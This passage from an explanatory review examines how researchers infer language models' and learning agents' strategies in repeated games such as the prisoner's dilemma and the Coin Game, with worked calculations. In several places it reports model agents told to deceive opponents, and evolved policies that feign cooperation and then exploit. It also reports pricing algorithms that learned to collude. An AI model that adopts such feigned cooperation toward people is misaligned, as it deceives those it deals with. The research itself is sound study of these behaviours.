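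Noise did the most damage to Claude's cooperative strategies. They averaged 2.07 points a round, less than the 2.25 that two players using tit-for-tat, the simplest form of reciprocity, would average at this level of noise. The researchers infer that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. That estimate is somewhat too high. Reversed moves alone leave the players mismatched in at least 18% of rounds, so with an average of 2.07, at most 42% of rounds can have ended in mutual defection. With the Prose prompt, the same pairing averaged 2.51. A story about people may have made it easier for Claude to treat a defection as an accident, though the three attitudes also became hard to tell apart.

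### Which attitude takes over a population

Willis and colleagues then modeled what would happen if users copied whatever worked, using a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size. Each of twelve players has an attitude, and for every match a player draws at random one of the 25 programs for that attitude. After everyone has played everyone else, the process picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until only one attitude is left.

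The researchers ran the process 100 times for each condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over.

| Strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive | With noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
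| Claude, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggression would take over in 33% of runs from the first starting point and 67% from the second. With 100 runs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so no figure in the table shows aggression doing better than chance.

The payoffs explain the high figure of 66% for GPT-4o. At the start of such a run, an aggressive player meets seven aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral opponents. Its expected total per round across the 11 matches is 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37. A cooperative player's is 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38. Selection therefore barely favors either type, and the larger group usually wins by chance. With more than eight aggressive players, aggression would have the advantage.

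Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in most conditions. The researchers suggest that noise hides aggression, because a defection might be a mistake, which weakens the case for retaliating. Noise may also weaken selection. With Claude's Refine strategies, all nine pairings of attitudes earned between 1.95 and 2.24 points under noise, and the results drifted towards 33% and 67%, as expected when payoffs are this similar.

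### Programs that read each other's code

In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before play. A strategy can then depend on what the opponent would do as well as on what the opponent has done. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player gains by replacing only their own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies how language models play such games.

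Researchers first tested whether models can understand strategies written as code. They took 239 prisoner's dilemma programs from a public library and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when comments and class names were removed, and for 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. On the original code, Mistral Small scored 80% when it could reason first but 40% when it had to answer at once. Always giving the more common answer would have scored higher than 40%.

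The question covers only play against a constant cooperator, where forgiving and unforgiving strategies look alike. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model can read a program's rules for retaliation or forgiveness. Models did worse on programs that randomise, but some of those errors may be due to chance. A program that cooperates with probability 0.93 cooperates in all ten rounds about half the time.

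Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, play both sides in series of ten games, each ten rounds long. After each game, each agent saw the results and its opponent's program, then wrote a new strategy and program. Every agent had to maximise its score. Plain maximisers had no further constraint, cooperative agents had to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent but could defend themselves, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through the way they presented their code.

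In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten games. The first ones analysed the opponent's code most heavily, and later ones mostly used variants of tit-for-tat instead. All three kinds of agent tended to score highest against cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-scoring kinds of agent become more common, the agents could end up all cooperative or all deceptive.

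GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit it and only they used feints with any frequency. The judge's input included each agent's written plan as well as its code, so some of these labels may describe what an agent intended rather than what its program did.

In a further experiment, two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, and played ten 20-round games. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation, which is the only conditional probability reported. They cooperated in 37 of the other 94 moves, which were opening moves or followed a defection. The results don't divide those 37 among the first round, CD, DC and DD, so the programs' rates of retaliation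 and forgiveness are unknown.

### One generated strategy, traced through five steps

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one of Kimi K2's plans in full, along with its program. The plan is for their second game, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around. The grid always holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns a point for taking either coin, but taking the other player's colour makes that player lose two points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

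The agent played blue and had the deceptive objective. It noted in its plan that red's last program followed a simple fixed rule, so blue could predict red's reply to each possible move and pick the move that led to the best point difference. The plan also included a decoy function to make the program look harmless, and three rules for breaking ties.

The program does less than this. It has no decoy and no rules for ties, and it counts taking a red coin as worth 2, although this changes the difference in points by 3. Most importantly, the function that predicts red's reply receives blue's new position but never uses it, so the predicted reply is the same for every move blue considers. Subtracting its value from every score cannot change which score is highest. The program therefore takes the red coin if it is one step away, otherwise takes the blue coin if it is one step away, and otherwise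 makes the first move on the list.

The trace below assumes that "up" comes first on that list, as it does in the plan, and that the red player reaches no coins. Coin positions are relative to the blue player, and a new coin appears somewhere each time one is collected.

| Step | Red coin | Blue coin | Program's move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step right | One step up | Right | Takes red: blue +1, red −2 |
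| 2 | Diagonal | Diagonal | Up, because all moves score the same | Nothing |
| 3 | Diagonal | One step left | Left | Takes blue: blue +1 |
| 4 | Diagonal | Diagonal | Up, because all moves score the same | Nothing |
| 5 | One step left | Diagonal | Left | Takes red: blue +1, red −2 |

Blue leads by 3 points to −4, so the score doesn't reveal a fault. On such a small grid, moving up repeatedly soon brings a coin within reach. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the program as a minimax search that looks one move ahead, which fits its plan but not the moves it chooses. The program receives the full history of both players' moves but doesn't use it, so it would take red's coins whether or not red had ever taken a blue one.

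### Checking thousands of programs

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to generate 9,216 strategies for three games with more than two players. Unlike in the 2025 study, each model coded its own strategies, and there were too many programs to trace by hand. Almost all of them ran at the first attempt, and the researchers discarded only those that failed to run. They kept programs with faulty strategic logic because they considered the faults part of the model's behaviour.

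This treats the program as the object of study, which makes sense for predicting what a deployed program will do. It does not measure how often the program departs from the description. The Coin Game program above also runs without errors.

To compare the strategies, the researchers ran each program in a four-player, seven-round version of its game. The three opponents together make zero to three cooperative moves in a round, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 possible histories of their moves. The researchers ran each program 30 times on every history because a program may randomise. This covers everything the opponents could do, but not mistaken moves by the program itself.

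The written strategies contain conditional rules that an average cooperation rate would not reveal. In a public goods game, where contributions benefit the whole group, each model wrote strategies to serve the group. On average, Claude's and GPT's strategies were closest to a rule that cooperates if at least one of the three opponents cooperated in the last round, while Gemini's were closest to one that cooperates only if all three did.

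### Programs that models revise after playing

In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, presented at ICLR in 2026, models write complete Python policies, play them against a changing collection of past winners, and revise them based on the results. With five different models, this produced cooperative policies that beat standard reciprocal algorithms, as well as deceptive policies that first appear cooperative, then draw the opponent in, and finally exploit it. A short questionnaire about recent rounds could easily miss a deceptive policy, because the policy's early answers would look cooperative.

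*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also have a model rewrite a program repeatedly, but in both papers every player runs the same code. The feedback therefore rewards coordination with copies and does little to shape how the program responds to a hostile player running different code.

Revising a program improves its play but makes it less informative about the model that wrote it. After many rounds of selection, a rule for retaliation may survive because it beat the other programs in the pool, and a model with quite different initial tendencies might have arrived at the same rule.

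### Evidence about the model's own disposition

The neutral strategies in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues come closest to showing what a model does when nobody tells it how to behave. They were nearly as cooperative as the strategies requested as cooperative. The researchers suggest that the models may lean towards cooperation, perhaps because of training meant to align them with human values, or that they may have trouble distinguishing neutral from cooperative attitudes in this game. A model might also write down tit-for-tat because it is familiar, whatever the model's own tendencies. The Prose prompt should have reduced this effect, but both models still produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies in response to it.

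If a program expresses a stable disposition, eliciting the strategy in a different way should give a similar result. This does not seem to hold for GPT-4o. When Pal and colleagues asked it about one round at a time, its baseline answers exactly matched grim trigger. Two players using that memory-one rule would average only 1.37 points a round with 10% noise. GPT-4o's neutral programs averaged 2.55 against one another, more than two tit-for-tat players would, so the written strategies must be far more forgiving than its round-by-round answers.

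The two studies differ in more than method. Pal and colleagues gave the model no goal and did not let it explain its answers, while the model that wrote the programs could set out a plan for a game of 1,000 rounds. The strategy attributed to GPT-4o depends on how a researcher asks for it, but comparing the two studies does not establish which version is closer to how GPT-4o actually plays.

A proper test would have the same model write a program for a repeated game and also play that game turn by turn, under the same instructions. A limited search found no study that does this. The nearest comparison is *AutoHarness* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for 16 single-player text games and improved them over up to 256 attempts. The programs received an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, both of which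 chose each move directly. These figures compare different models and measure only success, and the games have no opponent to forgive or punish.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could have a model play a set of games move by move, run its program on each history that came up, and count how often the program's move matches the model's. The comparison should be separate for CC, CD, DC and DD, because overall agreement can be high even when the program and the model disagree after rare histories, as with the overrides in Romero and Rosokha's experiment.

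## Inferring strategies from the games that language models play

A researcher can infer a language model's strategy from its moves in games instead of asking the model to state it. Every move comes from an actual game, but the researcher learns only about the histories that those games reached. Researchers have inferred strategies by counting how often a model cooperates after each outcome, by estimating which mixture of known strategies best accounts for its moves, and by training a classifier on simulated players and then applying it to the model's games.

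### Counting cooperation after each outcome

The simplest estimate of pCD is the fraction of rounds immediately after CD in which the agent cooperated. The same method estimates the other three probabilities. For an agent with a memory-one strategy, these estimates approach the true values as observations accumulate.

For an agent with a longer memory, each estimate is an average over many histories, and that average depends on the opponent. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-two-tats against an opponent who cooperates at random with a fixed probability. After the opponent defects, the agent cooperates if the opponent cooperated in the round before, and otherwise defects. So its measured rate of cooperation after a defection is 90% against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, and 50% against one who cooperates half the time. The agent looks much less forgiving in the second case, although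 it follows the same deterministic rule in both. The same problem arises with any language model that reads the whole record before each move.

The opponent also determines how many observations there are for each outcome. The table gives the expected number of times an agent moves after each outcome in a 100-round game.

| Opponent | Agent | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
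| Always defects | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98 |
| Defects only in round one | Tit-for-tat | 97 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects only in round one | Grim trigger | 0 | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| Cooperates 90% of the time at random | Tit-for-tat | 80 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Cooperates 90% of the time at random | Grim trigger | 9 | 1 | 80 | 9 |
| Cooperates 50% of the time at random | Tit-for-tat | 25 | 25 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
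| Cooperates 50% of the time at random | Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

Against an opponent that cooperates or defects by coin toss, a tit-for-tat player reaches all four outcomes about equally often. A grim-trigger player defects in every round after the opponent's first defection, so CC and CD never recur and a whole game yields only one observation of its pCD. The researcher can choose the opponent but cannot fix the number of observations of each outcome in advance, because it also depends on the strategy they are trying to infer.

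Another drawback of random opponents is that their moves don't depend on what the agent does, so retaliation achieves nothing and the best reply is to defect in every round. An agent that notices this will start defecting even after both players cooperated, although it might cooperate indefinitely with a player who reciprocates.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

The best-known inference of a strategy from play against a scripted opponent concerns OpenAI's GPT-4, which has long since been replaced. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and four other models played ten-round games, knowing the length in advance. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player nothing. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round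 and defected in the rest.

The researchers checked whether their wording had caused GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. They changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, tried two cover stories, added explicit goals and lengthened the game. GPT-4 remained reluctant. Across the variations in option names and units, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two cases, both with coins.

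Information about the other player made more difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

The researchers describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but its play is also consistent with maximizing its own payoff. GPT-4 earned 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 points against this opponent, 16 more than the 0 + 10 + 8 × 8 = 74 that a more forgiving tit-for-tat player would have earned. The opponent never punished defection, so defecting from round two onwards was the best possible reply. As the researchers note, permanent defection is also the equilibrium of a game whose length both players know.

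This game isn't enough to identify GPT-4's rule either. It shows that p0 is 1 and that pCD and pDC are 0, which fits both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Those strategies differ only after mutual defection (DD), which never occurs in this game. The researchers also observed that GPT-4 mostly defected once another agent had done so, which favours grim trigger. An opponent that defected in the first two rounds would have provided a direct test.

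A model may also be able to predict its opponent better than its moves suggest. The study included the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players score only if they choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Against an opponent that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred one. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's next move, it did so correctly from round five onwards. It began to alternate only when they prompted it to predict the opponent's move before each choice. The same prompt slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when GPT-4 played against people.

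### Estimating a mixture of known strategies

Economists developed the *Strategy Frequency Estimation Method* for experiments with people. The researcher first draws up a menu of strategies, each of which prescribes a move after every history. The method assumes that a player follows one of them throughout a game but makes the wrong move with probability ε. If the moves in game i agree with strategy k in a rounds and disagree in b rounds, strategy k gives that game a likelihood of (1 − ε)^a × ε^b. Across all games, the likelihood is

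L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ φₖ (1 − ε)^(aᵢₖ) ε^(bᵢₖ)

where φₖ is the share of games in which the player uses strategy k. The shares add up to 1. A computer then finds the shares and the error rate that make L as large as possible.

Suppose the opponent cooperates in every round of a ten-round game except the third, and the agent cooperates in every round except the fourth. Tit-for-tat predicts all ten of the agent's moves, always cooperate predicts nine and grim trigger predicts four. With ε = 0.05, the three likelihoods are

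- tit-for-tat: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599
- always cooperate: 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.032
- grim trigger: 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.00000001

If all three were equally likely beforehand, tit-for-tat now has a probability of 95%.

Suppose the researcher has 20 games against this opponent, and the agent plays exactly like tit-for-tat in 14 and exactly like grim trigger in 6. The estimated shares are 70% tit-for-tat and 30% grim trigger, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. Adding 80 games in which nobody defects changes neither the estimates nor the standard error, because all three strategies predict those games equally well. Even if the researcher reported results from all 100 games, only the original 20 would inform the estimates.

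The shares mean something different when the method is applied to a language model. In an experiment with people, 70% tit-for-tat means that about seven people in ten play it. For a single model, it means that the model's games resemble tit-for-tat 70% of the time, which can happen without the model ever choosing a strategy for the whole game. One model might decide afresh after each defection whether to retaliate, and do so 70% of the time. Another might pick a strategy before each game, choosing tit-for-tat 70% of the time and always cooperate otherwise. Both produce the same record against an opponent who defects once per game. If the opponent defects twice, at well-separated moments, the first model retaliates exactly once in 42% of games, while the second retaliates either both times or not at all.

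The results also depend on which strategies are listed. If an agent's real strategy is missing, the method assigns its games to the closest listed strategies and raises the error rate, ε, to account for the moves they don't explain. An estimated ε of 0.2, for example, would mean that even the best-fitting mixture gets about one move in five wrong. Readers therefore need the error rate alongside the shares.

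### A hundred rounds against random opponents

*Nicer Than Humans* applied this method to three older models, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with probability α, for a range of values of α. The prompt contained an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run and a list of the last ten rounds. The menu of strategies contained tit-for-tat (both the standard version and one that opens with defection), grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and random play.

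| Model | How often it cooperated | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Almost never up to α = 0.4, with a steep rise between 0.6 and 0.7 | Grim trigger, then always cooperate above about α = 0.6 |
| Llama 3 | Less than 30% for every α below 1, nearly 100% at α = 1 | Grim trigger throughout |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% to 40% for α below 0.5, and less than 100% even at α = 1 | Grim trigger, then always cooperate above about α = 0.6 |

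The researchers computed a score for each game and averaged the scores. They say the scores need not add up to 1, so the scores are better read as degrees of resemblance than as shares of a mixture.

Grim trigger is hard to tell from always defect in these games. Against a coin-tossing opponent, a grim-trigger player cooperates in only two of the 100 rounds on average, so only the first few moves distinguish the two strategies. Llama 3's near-total cooperation at α = 1 is better evidence of grim trigger, which explains both that cooperation and the defection elsewhere, while always defect explains only the defection. But a model that opened with cooperation and then inferred that its opponent was random would play much like grim trigger, and it would be right to defect. Moreover, if an opponent first defected in round three, the prompt no longer showed that move by round 80, so Llama 3 could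 have inferred it only from later rounds and the running scores.

The change in Llama 2's label from grim trigger to always cooperate probably doesn't mean that it had two strategies. An agent that cooperates only if its opponent cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds would, against random opponents, cooperate 5% of the time at α = 0.4, 38% at 0.6, 65% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.9. This is close to the curve reported for Llama 2. Nothing shows that Llama 2 followed this rule, but if it did, the method would have had to report a switch between two strategies that it never used, because the menu contained nothing like the rule.

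Long games have an advantage in detecting rare defections. GPT-3.5 never defected in more than half of its 100-round games against a permanent cooperator. If it had the same small probability of defecting in every round, a probability of 0.7% would leave half of the games without a defection. At that rate, fifty separate questions about CC would produce no defections about 70% of the time.

The researchers also measured traits such as niceness, which means not being the first to defect, but this measure depends heavily on the opponent. A player whose opponent defects in round one needs to cooperate only once to count as nice, while a player whose opponent always cooperates must do so 100 times. Tit-for-tat is nice, forgiving and retaliatory. The three models usually counted as nice, but none showed all three traits together under any condition. The comparison in the paper's title has a similar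 weakness, because the models faced random opponents, whereas the people in the earlier experiments had played one another and could gain by building cooperation.

### Training a classifier on simulated players

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to identify a player's strategy from its sequence of moves. The training data came from simulated players who always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or played win-stay, lose-shift, so the correct label for each sequence was known. In some of the simulated games, each player had a 5% chance of making the wrong move. The best classifier was a neural network that reads a game one round at a time. The researchers applied it to games between language models and kept only the labels to which it gave a probability above 0.9.

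The same team extended this work in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Its classifier correctly identified the strategy in 98.4% of simulated ten-round games when choosing among four strategies. When a fifth strategy was added, its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.984 to 0.83.

Both papers appear to report results for the same games, played by four models that newer ones have since replaced. The table shows the share of labels assigned to win-stay, lose-shift.

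| Model | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 17.8% |
| Mistral Large | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 31.7% |

The two papers' figures for Llama are incompatible. The first paper covers only the first-named player in each game and the follow-up covers both, but if both players contributed similar numbers of labels, a 46.5% share among first players would still mean at least 23% overall. The first paper's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defaulting to always defect, a strategy that has a 45.1% share in the follow-up. A swapped label in the first paper is one possible explanation. Neither description of Llama is safe to use until someone resolves the discrepancy.

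In both papers, the classifier most often labeled GPT-4o's strategy win-stay, lose-shift, whereas Pal and colleagues obtained grim trigger when they asked GPT-4o about one round at a time. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because grim trigger was not among the classifier's labels, and win-stay, lose-shift matches grim trigger when the opponent defects only once.

### Games that fit several strategies

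When a record of one player's moves in a game satisfies the rules for several strategies, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* gives it all of their labels and counts it once under each. In the paper's main experiment, 2,914 records passed the 0.9 threshold, and 712 of them (24.4%) had more than one label.

The published counts make it possible to work out how many records fitted only one strategy.

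| Strategy | Published share of labels | Records with this label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| Always defect | 25.9% | 19.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 24.0% | 17.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the tit-for-tat labels came from records that also fitted another strategy. Most of those records were games in which both players always defected or both always cooperated, so the player never had a chance to retaliate against an opponent who stopped cooperating or forgive one who stopped defecting. By the researchers' own counts, removing the ambiguous records would lower the share of tit-for-tat from 21% to 10% and raise that of always cooperate from 29% to 41%, although they write that the shares would shift by only a couple of percentage points.

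The problem is greater in a second experiment with three smaller open-weight models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B. The main analysis gave tit-for-tat about 41% of labels, and the researchers suggest that small models reciprocate by copying the opponent's last move. A stricter analysis of the same games, which gives each record a single label, put tit-for-tat below 3% at each of the three stake levels it covered. It labelled most records as always cooperate or always defect. The difference probably comes from how the two analyses treat ties, and it leaves little evidence that these models were copying their opponents.

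The classifier's high accuracy in training could not have revealed this problem, because the simulated players faced random opponents. Against an opponent that picks each move with equal probability, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in all ten rounds in only one game in 512 on average. Ambiguous games were therefore very rare in training, but they made up a quarter of the confident results when language models played each other. An ideal classifier would divide its confidence among the strategies that fit the game, and none of them would reach 0.9.

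Allowing for errors creates further false matches. Under the published rules, a 30-round record may depart twice from tit-for-tat or from win-stay, lose-shift, but never from always cooperate. A player who cooperates with a permanent cooperator but defects once by mistake in mid-game therefore matches both conditional strategies and not always cooperate.

### Stakes, languages and a possible reversal

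The main experiment in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested whether larger payoffs change how models play. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. As the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 10, always defect fell from about 39% to 18% of the inferred strategies. For GPT-4o it fell from 49% to 21%, while for Mistral it barely changed. These shares partly reflect the prompts, which told half of the players to be cooperative and half to be selfish.

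The researchers contrast this with a model of evolution, in which players copy more successful players and "always defect" takes over 97% of the population at the highest stakes. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the chance of copying someone in their model depends on the payoff difference multiplied by the strength of selection, so raising all payoffs tenfold is the same as making selection ten times stronger. A player who maximises expected points has no reason to change strategy when every payoff grows by the same factor, so theory does not generally predict more defection at higher stakes.

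Some of the defection at low stakes may also come from models that are trying to cooperate but misread the payoffs. The payoffs in these games are penalties, which players should keep low. At the standard multiplier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. A model that mistakes penalties for points to collect still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed. If both players choose the option that counts as defection, each gets 6 points instead of 2, and a player who alone chooses the other option gets 10. A cooperative model that made this mistake would therefore appear to defect.

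Although the prompts stated that lower penalties were better, Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was trying to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes, where the numbers were fractions such as 0.2 and 0.6. Comprehension questions like those in *Nicer Than Humans* would have shown how common this was. In the open-weight experiment, where the multiplier ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, cooperation was highest around 1 and 10. The models may have been responding to the stakes, or they may have had trouble with unusually small or large numbers.

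The effects of language are only partly consistent across models. In the original games, always defect made up about 40% of labels in Arabic and Vietnamese and about 21% to 23% in English, French and Chinese. Among the open-weight models, Arabic again had the highest share, at 34%, but Vietnamese had the lowest, at 10%.

### Tournaments against scripted strategies

A model meets more kinds of opponent in a tournament than in games against copies of itself, so the resulting histories are more varied. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments with scripted players such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and varied the stopping probability. They found that Google's Gemini models were quick to exploit cooperators and punish defectors, while OpenAI's models kept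 cooperating even when it hurt them. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation, both after being exploited (CD) and after exploiting an opponent (DC).

The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, often discussing how long the game might last and what the opponent was likely to do. These explanations could help when moves alone are ambiguous, for instance in telling whether a player is still punishing a defection or is exploiting its opponent. But they are the model's own account, so a researcher needs to check that they predict its later moves. Evolution also complicates inference, because successful players multiply and change the mix of opponents. A model's cooperation rates in a population full of defectors therefore average over different histories than its rates in a friendly population.

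In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used a much larger field of 240 scripted strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing met 20 times. They report that language models did as well as or better than the best classical strategies. They don't name the models, so the result can't be attributed to a particular one. They also count wins, which are a poor guide to good play in this game. For example, tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points even though it never outscores its opponent within a match.

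In another test, the opponent changed strategy mid-game. This is useful because it produces histories that opponents with a single strategy never would, but the results are hard to trust. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, whereas in their table the models took 3.7 rounds and the people 5.4. Only ten people took part. The table also lists a payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated in 81.4% of moves, but under the stated rules such a player could average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points a round.

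A small set of purpose-built opponents would be more useful than a large field for learning how a model retaliates and forgives. An opponent could play tit-for-tat but also defect at planned moments, sometimes once and sometimes twice in a row. The model would then encounter CD and DD against an opponent that responds to its moves, so permanent defection would no longer be the obvious best reply. If the opponent makes five well-spaced defections in a 100-round game, a model that returns to cooperation each time gives five observations of its response to an unprovoked defection. Ten games would then match the 50 calls that Pal and colleagues made for each history. A model that never returns to cooperation gives only one observation per game, so the same precision would take 50 games.

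## Reading and testing the policies of trained learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which moves earn the most points. Many agents trained this way store their rule in a form that anyone can read, so a researcher doesn't need to infer it from their moves.

### Reading a strategy from a table

*Q-learning*, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each move. For a memory-one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the table has five rows: one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Each entry, or *Q-value*, estimates the total points the agent will earn if it makes that move now and the best-looking moves afterwards, with each later round discounted by a further factor δ. After each round the program updates only the entry for the move it just made:

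new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points earned + δ × highest value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. During training, the agent usually makes the move with the highest value but sometimes explores by moving at random. After training, the researcher stops the updates and reads the strategy from the table by taking the move with the highest value in each row.

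Here is an invented table for an agent trained with a player who always cooperates, using Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9. All entries started as random numbers between 0 and 5.

| Last round | Value of C | Value of D | Moves made in training | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 48.0 | 50.0 | 2,000 | D |
| CC | 48.0 | 50.0 | 3,000 | D |
| CD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0 | C |
| DC | 48.0 | 50.0 | 15,000 | D |
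| DD | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0 | D |

Defecting forever against this player earns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points, and cooperating once before doing so earns 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. The strategy is therefore (0; 0, 1, 0, 0), which means the agent cooperates only when the other player has just exploited it. But training never updated the CD and DD rows, because the other player never defected. The apparent forgiveness after CD comes from the random starting values, and different ones could have produced always defect.

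Rows with only a few visits are only somewhat more reliable than rows with none. After n updates, an entry's starting value still has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.15, that is 52% after four updates and 4% after twenty. An entry can also be out of date, because agents visit unusual states mostly early in training, when they explore a lot, and an opponent that is learning at the same time may have changed how it plays since then.

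### Agents that learned tit-for-tat

A policy can also consist of the five cooperation probabilities themselves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of such agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator.

Their *naive learners* repeatedly adjusted the five numbers in whichever direction raised their own expected return, treating the other player as fixed. They learned to defect after every history. The alternative method, LOLA, takes into account that the other player is learning too. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ is the first agent's return, a naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to increase

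V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next adjustment that a naive opponent would make. Because that adjustment depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that steers the opponent's learning. Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection gives the opponent a reason to adjust towards cooperation. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. The reported probability of playing it was 81% when the agents could calculate the effect of each adjustment exactly, and 66% when they had to estimate it from sampled games. The baseline for these figures is about 21% rather than zero, because naive learners scored that much even though they always defected. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 points a round and naive pairs −1.98.

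Both kinds of agent had the same five numbers and could have represented tit-for-tat equally well, so the difference came from how they learned. The result doesn't show that self-interested learning generally leads to tit-for-tat, because LOLA agents had access to each other's policies and each assumed that the other was a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

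Foerster and colleagues also trained agents on the Coin Game, where the policy is a neural network. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. A neural network doesn't list a response for each situation, so to find out how an agent responds when the other player takes its coin, a researcher has to put it in that situation.

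### Forcing one agent to deviate

In the *forced-deviation test*, the researcher lets two agents that have finished learning settle into their usual play, overrides one agent's move for a single round, and then lets both follow their learned policies again. The other agent's next moves show whether it retaliates, and later rounds show whether the pair returns to cooperation.

The best-known use of the test is in economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program chose among 15 prices based on both firms' last prices, so its table had 225 rows. Charging a high price resembles cooperation, and undercutting the other firm resembles defection. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit,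 is about 1.92.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the firms' profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers knew what every program would do in every state, but the strategies varied so much between sessions that averaging them revealed no pattern. They therefore forced one firm to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period.

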